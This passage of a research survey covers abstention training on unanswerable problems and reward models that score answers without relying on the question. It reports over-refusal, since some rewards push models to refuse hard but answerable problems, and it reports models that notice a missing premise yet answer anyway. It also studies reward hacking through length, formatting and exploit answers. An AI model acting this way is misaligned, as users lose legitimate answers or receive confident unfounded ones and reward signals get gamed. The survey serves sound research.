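| o1 | Yes | 78.0 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 76.0 | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 6.0 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle missing premises worse than non-reasoning models. Response length supports this, as it more than doubled for all three reasoning models in the table. The answers support it less, since o1 declined to answer most often on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 fits their description best. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

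*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of unanswerable question. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises or have no known answer. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The researchers made some mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

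One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each declined to give a definite answer to unanswerable questions. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models did worse than the ordinary models they were built from, by 24% on average, even in mathematics, the main focus of reasoning training. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in these results may not mean much.

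Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of models after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the models less likely to decline to answer. But on questions with missing context, most of the drop came at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few incomplete questions. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

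### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the effect of reinforcement learning and a remedy for it. In this kind of training, a model writes answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Song and colleagues used about 40,000 competition problems and had another model, o3-mini, make some of them unanswerable in one of five ways:

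- deleting a necessary fact
- making a fact vague, for example by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers"
- adding conditions that conflict with reality
- asking about something the problem does not mention
- deleting the question itself

o3-mini chose the type of change and could leave a problem alone if no change would look natural. When two of the researchers checked 300 of its problems by hand, they judged 86.93% to be properly unanswerable. About one in eight training examples of this kind therefore rewards a refusal that isn't justified.

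Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 for giving the right answer to an answerable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. A simple rule assigned these rewards, so training did not depend on a learned reward model, which might give the question too little weight.

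Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only answerable problems, lowered refusal rates that were already modest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people, fell from 30% to 8%. The next table compares this training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data. SelfAware contains factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located. AMC is a competition with only 40 problems, and the researchers averaged eight runs on it.

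| Model | Refused, UMWP (%) | Refused, SelfAware (%) | Correct, GSM8K (%) | Correct, AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Training had lowered the three larger models' refusal rates, and the mixture raised them well above their original level. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of the data. It lost ten points on AMC even when it hardly refused, so refusals can't explain that loss. AMC has so few problems that some of the loss may be noise.

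Song and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on solvable problems as minimal, which is fair for most of their tests at 10%. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. They don't report how much of the drop came from refusals and how much from wrong answers.

The reward explains much of this pattern. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, given its text, and $a$ the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Answering earns $(1-q)\,a$ on average and refusing earns $q$, so refusing pays better when

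$$q > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

In ordinary training, the probability $q$ that a problem is unanswerable is always zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than refusing. Once the data include unanswerable problems, the value of $q$ above which refusing is better depends on the problem's difficulty. It is 0.47 if the model would solve the problem 90% of the time, and 0.17 if it would solve it 20% of the time. The reward therefore encourages a model to refuse hard problems on fairly weak evidence that something is missing. If half of the problems are unanswerable, a model that always refuses earns at least as much reward as one that always answers.

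### From equal probabilities to a stated refusal

This training has the same purpose as the entropy regularisation of 2018, but the two methods differ at almost every step.

| Step | Entropy regularisation on reduced inputs | Reinforcement learning with unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Making the inputs | Delete the words that matter least to the model being trained | Have another model remove or change something the solution needs |
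| What they look like | Mostly fragments | Mostly complete problems |
| Target | Equal probability for every label | The words "I don't know" |
| Training signal | The gradient of the entropy | A reward for each refusal the model writes |
| When the signal fades | The model is almost certain of one label | The model almost never writes a refusal |
| Main test | Length of newly reduced inputs | Refusal rate on unanswerable problems |

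The new method trains the model to refuse explicitly, which makes it closer to the "no answer" option in SQuAD 2.0 and the extra "invalid" class of 2021 than to methods that target equal probabilities. That target would make little sense for a language model, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step and a uniform choice would produce gibberish.

The choice of inputs probably matters most. A model could do well on the 2018 test just by becoming unsure about odd text. A fluent problem with one missing number is harder to reject on style alone, although o3-mini's changes may have left patterns. The good results on UMWP, which has a different origin, suggest that such patterns do not fully explain the models' performance.

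The last difference in the table is practical. If a model never writes "I don't know", it never earns the reward for that answer, so training cannot reinforce it. The instruction at the end of each prompt makes a first refusal more likely. The smallest model may also have needed a larger share of unanswerable problems because it produced too few refusals early in training.

### Asking for what is missing

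A model can often give a more useful response than a bare refusal. When someone asks about the dog's medicine, it could ask for the dog's weight or answer "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs". *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' problems to train a small model to refuse first and then name the missing information or ask for it.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference among responses into the training reward. A program lays out the steps of a solution as a graph, then removes or alters a condition the solution depends on. A response to such a problem scores 1.0 for asking about the gap, 0.6 for giving an answer with a variable in place of the missing number, and 0.3 for refusing. An answer that states its assumption scores −0.3, and one that invents a number without saying so scores −1.0. About 30% of the training problems have a missing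 premise.

They compared this with their own version of Song and colleagues' method on newer models. The behaviour score in the table, measured on 274 problems with missing premises, is higher when a model asks, answers conditionally or refuses.

| Model and training | Behaviour score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answerable problems only | 8.66 | 93.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 |
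| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for asking | 51.73 | 91.50 |
| Qwen3-14B, answerable problems only | 5.29 | 94.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for "I don't know" | 49.43 | 89.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for asking | 57.20 | 90.60 |

Before any reinforcement learning, the two models had scored 22.81 and 29.20, so training on answerable problems again made them worse at handling incomplete questions. The "I don't know" reward also seems to reduce accuracy more here than in the original study. On Qwen3-8B it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.83 points, nearly doubling the error rate from 6.2% to 12.0%. Rewarding the models for asking questions instead lowered accuracy by 2.35 points on the smaller model and 4.24 on the larger one.

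The behaviour scores are weaker evidence that asking is better, because they use the same ranking of responses as the reward, so a model trained to ask will score well. The evidence against widespread over-refusal is more independent. On LiveBench, a broad collection of answerable tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 59.0 both after training on answerable problems only and after training with the reward for asking. On SciBench, a set of science problems, it scored 56.0 and 53.7 respectively.

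### Detecting a gap and then answering anyway

Some models write that a fact is missing and then answer as if it weren't. Fan et al. and Kirichenko et al. both saw this in reasoning traces. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but that the models don't state this in their answers.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often models detect that information is missing and how often they refuse to answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 21.1% to 63.6%, though its reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the refusal rate rose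 from 18.6% to 52.7%, and the detection rate reached 64.7%.

Assuming the models refused only when they had detected the gap, the Qwen model missed it in 22.2% of cases and detected it but answered anyway in 14.2%. For the DeepSeek model, the figures are 35.3% and 12.0%. After this training, both models therefore missed the gap more often than they detected it and answered anyway.

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, mainly addresses the other problem. The model has to state whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it, and it must decline if its verdict is "unanswerable". Gu and colleagues report that the models then decline in nearly all cases where they detect a gap. This is partly because the required format doesn't allow a solution after that verdict. They also report better refusal rates on several outside datasets.

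Their reward guards more strongly against over-refusal than the one Song and colleagues used, because refusing an answerable question costs a point. Refusing now earns $2q-1$ on average, and it pays only when

$$q > \frac{1+a}{2+a}$$

Apart from a small adjustment for length, refusing is the better choice when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.66 for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time and 0.55 for one it would solve 20% of the time. It is above 0.5 at every level of difficulty.

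*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards reasoning that checks efficiently whether a task contains everything it needs, and also compares models with people. People sometimes answered unanswerable questions too, often because they made a specific assumption, so a definite answer to an incomplete question does not always mean the reader failed to notice the missing information.

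### Carry-over to other kinds of missing information

Training on altered competition problems clearly helps with other unanswerable mathematics problems. Song and colleagues found this on UMWP, and Tong and colleagues found it on UMWP and on Song and colleagues' problems. But Song and colleagues trained on all five kinds of alteration at once, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained only on deleted facts would also reject impossible conditions. In the 2021 experiments, which used one transformation at a time, transfer was very uneven.

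The most striking result is the rise from 1% to 94% on SelfAware. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but their tests don't establish that, because their SelfAware test contains only unanswerable factual questions and all of their answerable tests are mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing on the other tests. Testing the model on answerable factual questions would show whether it does this.

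These methods may have limits. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly. Some of the wrong answers drew on what the model had learned about the subject of the question, and others did not. After training on the second kind, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of the first. The questions were complete and the model lacked the knowledge to answer them, so the result is only indirect evidence about missing premises. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) adds that recent methods of this type have used tasks where someone can check objectively whether a premise is missing or an answer is right. In many ordinary requests, how much information is enough is a matter of judgement.

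### Input reduction after refusal training

No published study seems to have run input reduction on a language model before and after any of this training. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* shortens prompts but does not retrain any models. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) removes words from questions by part of speech, in nested levels. It applies the same filter to every question rather than searching for the words a particular model can do without.

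In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher would run input reduction on solvable problems, train the model on unanswerable ones, and run the reduction again. The reduced problems would probably be longer the second time, because a refusal counts as a changed answer and stops the reduction. To find out whether the model had learned which facts a problem needs, the researcher would have to check whether it first refuses when a necessary fact disappears or as soon as the wording becomes odd.

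## Reward models that score an answer without the question, 2024 to 2026

Song and colleagues could reward refusals with a simple rule because they knew which problems were unanswerable. For most requests, such as those for advice or an essay, no rule can check the answer. Developers therefore train a reward model to score answers to questions, and use its scores to train a language model. The question and answer correspond to the premise and hypothesis in NLI. If the reward model scores answers by features that have little to do with the question, the language model learns to produce those features.

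### Learning a score from pairs

The training data are preference pairs. Each contains a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a rater chose and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Widening the gap to 2.0 lowers the loss to 0.13. Some reward models instead read both answers together and predict which is better.

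Both answers in a training pair usually address the same prompt, so a reward model gains little by checking whether they do. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) blame this for reward models' reliance on length and formatting. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of their 700,000 training pairs. A model that always scores the longer answer 0.41 higher would have an average loss of 0.67 on this data, slightly below the 0.69 from scoring both answers equally. If the chosen answer were longer 80% of the time, the best fixed bonus for the longer answer would lower the loss to 0.50.

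A reward model can also favor longer answers when raters don't care about length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a preference that depends only on an answer's content, where a hidden factor makes better answers longer. The simulated reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of the content. It gives length a weight of about 0.53 because length helps predict quality.

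### Removing or replacing the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models for mathematics need the question. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then repeated the selection after removing the question or replacing it with one from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

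| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Full question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, scores the outcome, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(The paper prints 64.7 for the 7B model with the wrong question, but its four scores average 64.5.)

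Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor. That is fair for the Skywork models, although selection helped them by only two or three points even with the question. The Llama models, however, lost about a quarter of the benefit of selection.

The last column is evidence against the idea that these models ignore the question, because a wrong question removed the whole benefit for three of the four. A likelier explanation is that a written solution usually repeats the numbers and facts of its problem, so the model can infer much of a missing question. Similarly, LLaMA-2 sometimes inferred a missing question from its multiple-choice options.

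Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, and the scores changed a lot, especially on GSM8K. They take this as a sign that the models check for consistency rather than understand the problem. But a model that understood the problem should change its score too, because a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. A better test would change "more" to "fewer" and leave the numbers alone, so that a model could not pass by matching numbers.

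These four models also learned from solutions marked right or wrong, not from preference pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

In robust reward model training (RRM), Liu and colleagues changed the preference data so that an answer's surface features would no longer predict which answer wins.

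1. Match each prompt with two others drawn at random. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, so this gives six answers.
2. Show every possible pair of these answers with the first prompt. There are 15 pairs, one of which is the original.
3. If only one answer in a pair was written for the prompt, label it the winner. If neither was, label the pair a tie.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and keep those where its probability is at least 0.2 away from the label.
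5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" The chosen answer is "About six minutes. Then cool it in cold water so that it stops cooking." The rejected answer is "Ten minutes." The other two prompts ask how to repot a fern and what the capital of Peru is.

| Pair shown with the egg question | Number of pairs | Label |
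|---|---|---|
| Both egg answers | 1 | The chosen answer wins, as before |
| An egg answer and a fern or Peru answer | 8 | The egg answer wins |
| Two fern or Peru answers | 6 | Tie |

The short answer "Ten minutes." now beats a long, neatly formatted answer about ferns. In the eight mixed pairs, the winner is as likely to be the shorter answer as the longer one. If length predicts the winner in 60% of the original pairs, it predicts the winner in only about 51% of all pairs once the mixed ones are included. Filtering shifts the balance further toward shorter answers, and the winners in the final data were shorter on average than the losers.

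Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these pairs removes the influence of such artifacts, but the labels alone don't guarantee this. A reward model could give every off-topic answer a score of 0 and every on-topic answer 5 points plus 0.01 per word. It would rank all the mixed pairs correctly and score two off-topic answers equally, as the new labels require. But it would still score the longer of two on-topic answers higher, and this case matters most because reward models mostly compare on-topic answers in practice.

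Their experiments suggest that the trained model did not learn such a rule. In one, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model.

### Effects on the language model

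Liu and colleagues also trained language models with the scores. For each prompt, a model wrote five answers, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the best answer more likely relative to the worst. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often the trained model's answers beat GPT-4's, with and without a correction for length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations. The comparison includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality.

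| Reward model | Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Win rate, uncorrected (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

The corrected win rate rose by 19 points with RRM and by almost 15 with ODIN, which addresses only length. Most of the improvement may therefore come from shorter answers. The uncorrected win rate rose by only about two points. The ties contributed little, although they are the only new examples in which the same two answers get a different label when the question changes.

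RRM was also trained on more data than the ordinary model, 2.4 million examples compared with 700,000. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through the data was best, which suggests that training the ordinary model for longer would not have closed the gap. They did not compare RRM with a model trained on an equally large set of ordinary preference pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

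*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later retrained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. Their results are a rare check on how well the original finding holds up. Both papers and the original RRM paper used the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows how many points RRM gained or lost compared with ordinary training.

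| Study and type of reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average, including easy chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, reads both answers | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, reads both answers | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |

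The gain on difficult chat questions appears in every study, but the effects on safety and reasoning are positive in some studies and negative in others. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffers less from artifacts, but because the effect varies between studies, this does not convincingly explain the drop they saw. The losses on safety are easier to explain, because RRM labels a harmful answer the winner whenever it is the only one on topic, and labels a harmful and a harmless answer a tie if both are off topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose filtering out such pairs.

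### Changing one quality at a time

Because off-topic answers are easy to reject, Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to create harder pairs, in which the answers differ in a quality that should matter.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version of each pair is the winner.
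3. The researchers take both original and rewritten pairs, put them under an unrelated question and label them ties.
4. They filter the new pairs much as RRM does and train on everything together.

For the egg question, Gemini might make the chosen answer less accurate: "About twelve minutes. Then cool it in cold water so that it stops cooking." The reward model should score the original higher than this version, and it can't use length or style to tell them apart. When the same two answers are paired with the question about the capital of Peru, it should score them equally.

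Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores in a pair. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the second sum, which would reward large differences between tied answers.) The tie term is smallest when the two scores are equal.

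A model that ignores the question has to give the two egg answers the same $\Delta$ under both questions. Its total loss is lowest, at 1.12, when $\Delta$ is 1.10. A model that uses the question can make $\Delta$ large under the egg question and bring it to zero under the Peru question, which reduces the total loss to nearly 0.69. Training therefore favors using the question, although a model can get the tie right just by detecting that neither answer mentions Peru.

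Ties also help correct for imperfect rewriting. Improving an answer often makes it longer, so the model could again learn to use length as a cue. Putting the same pair under an unrelated question, as a tie, gives the model an example in which the longer answer should not score higher. Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tie, including paraphrases of the same answer. Every kind beat training without ties, and unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench.

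The next table gives accuracy for models that read both answers together and were trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples while mostly preserving their meaning, for instance by adding quotation marks, typos or irrelevant code.

| Training | UltraFeedback (%) | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
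| Crome, rewritten by Gemini | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |
| Crome, rewritten by Gemma-3-27B | | 85.15 | 67.90 |

Crome and RRM both trained on about 3.5 times the original number of pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain Crome's lead over RRM, though it could explain part of its lead over ordinary training. When the weaker Gemma model did the rewriting instead of Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues stress that Crome still wins, but the drop suggests that some of its advantage comes from knowledge passed on from Gemini.

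The Crome experiments used its scores only to pick the best of several answers from a fixed language model, not to train one. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's pick in 21.9%. On harmful prompts, choosing from more answers made the results less safe with both reward models, though the effect was smaller with Crome. Going from two answers to 32 raised the rate at which the selected answer complied from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

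### Recovering the question from the answer

Lu and colleagues added a measure of relevance to the loss. They first trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The decoder's error $s$ is low when the answer makes clear what the question was. $s$ was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it was lower for the chosen answer in a preference pair than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. This supports the original diagnosis that the two answers in a pair are about equally on topic, so a model learns little about relevance from them.

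They then froze the decoder and trained the reward model with

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\bigr)$$

where $k$ sets the weight of the decoder's errors. In the earlier example, the scores differed by 0.8 and training pushed them apart with a strength of $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If the chosen answer fits the question better and the added term is −0.5, the push rises to 0.43. If the rejected answer fits better and the term is +0.5, the push falls to 0.21. With enough data, the model learns the ordinary score minus $k$ times the error, so it gives more credit to answers that reveal their question.

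On RewardBench, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 85.42% with this loss, 83.09% with ordinary training and 84.38% with RRM. The ordinary model trained on the same 70,000 preference pairs, so the gain over it doesn't come from more preference data, though the decoder needed its own data. The researchers report the result for the best value of $k$, so it is somewhat optimistic. When they used the scores to select the best of eight answers, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

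Relevance can also be the wrong thing to reward. A good reply to a harmful request may refuse it and say little about its content, so the decoder's error is high. Lu and colleagues switched off the added term in extreme cases (about 7% of training pairs), but safety accuracy still fell slightly, from 89.73% to 88.24%.

### Comparison with hypothesis-only predictors

Like the work on hypothesis-only predictors in NLI, these remedies address models that rely on only part of their input. RRM and Crome change the training data, which makes them closer to Kaushik and colleagues' edited examples than to the product of experts or adversarial removal, which both need a second model during training. RRM also resembles Belinkov and colleagues' experiment with premises from other pairs. That experiment penalised some correct answers. RRM labels two off-topic answers as a tie, which is safer unless one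 of them is harmful.

Like a product of experts, Lu and colleagues' method adds a frozen model's output to the main model's before computing the loss. In NLI the frozen model supplied the shortcut, but here it favours the less relevant answer, so the main model has to learn relevance to compensate.

The NLI researchers also began by measuring how well a hypothesis-only model could perform. Liu and colleagues point out that showing a reward model a pair of answers under a different prompt would reveal how strongly it favours one of them regardless of the question. They don't report this measurement for either of their models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in their scores comes from relying less on surface features and how much from relying more on the question.

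### Tests in which the question decides

Accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show whether a reward model uses the question, because one answer may look better than the other without it. reWordBench doesn't show this either, since it tests whether a model keeps its preference after harmless changes, and a model that ignores the question could do well on that test.

Lu and colleagues came closer by rewriting good answers in three ways: a longer version, a shortened version of that, and a longer version that drifts slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher than the longer one only 24.6% of the time, although the content was the same. It scored the on-topic version higher than the off-topic one 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. With the new loss, these figures rose to 48.0% and 64.2%. The first is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignores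 length. The second is direct evidence that the model depends more on the question, although it still scored the off-topic answer higher in over a third of cases. Each figure is based on at most 300 answers, so its standard error is about three points or more.

*RMGAP* (2026) changes the prompt instead of the answer. Each item has four answers in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, and a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time, so it could get at most half of the comparisons right. Three widely used Skywork reward models averaged between 64.7% and 70.0%, so they evidently use the prompt, but their preferences often fail to change when a new prompt requires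 a different answer.

Surface features also remain a problem in recent models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring, and found severe failures on some types. Its remedy needs no further training. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its internal representation of the text by a weight vector $w$. The method uses a small set of example pairs to find the directions in that representation associated with exploits, and removes them from $w$:

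$$w' = w - UU^{\top}w$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. *HARVE* reports that this works better than fine-tuning and preserves general accuracy. The edit makes the score less sensitive to known exploits, but it adds nothing that would make the score depend more on the question.
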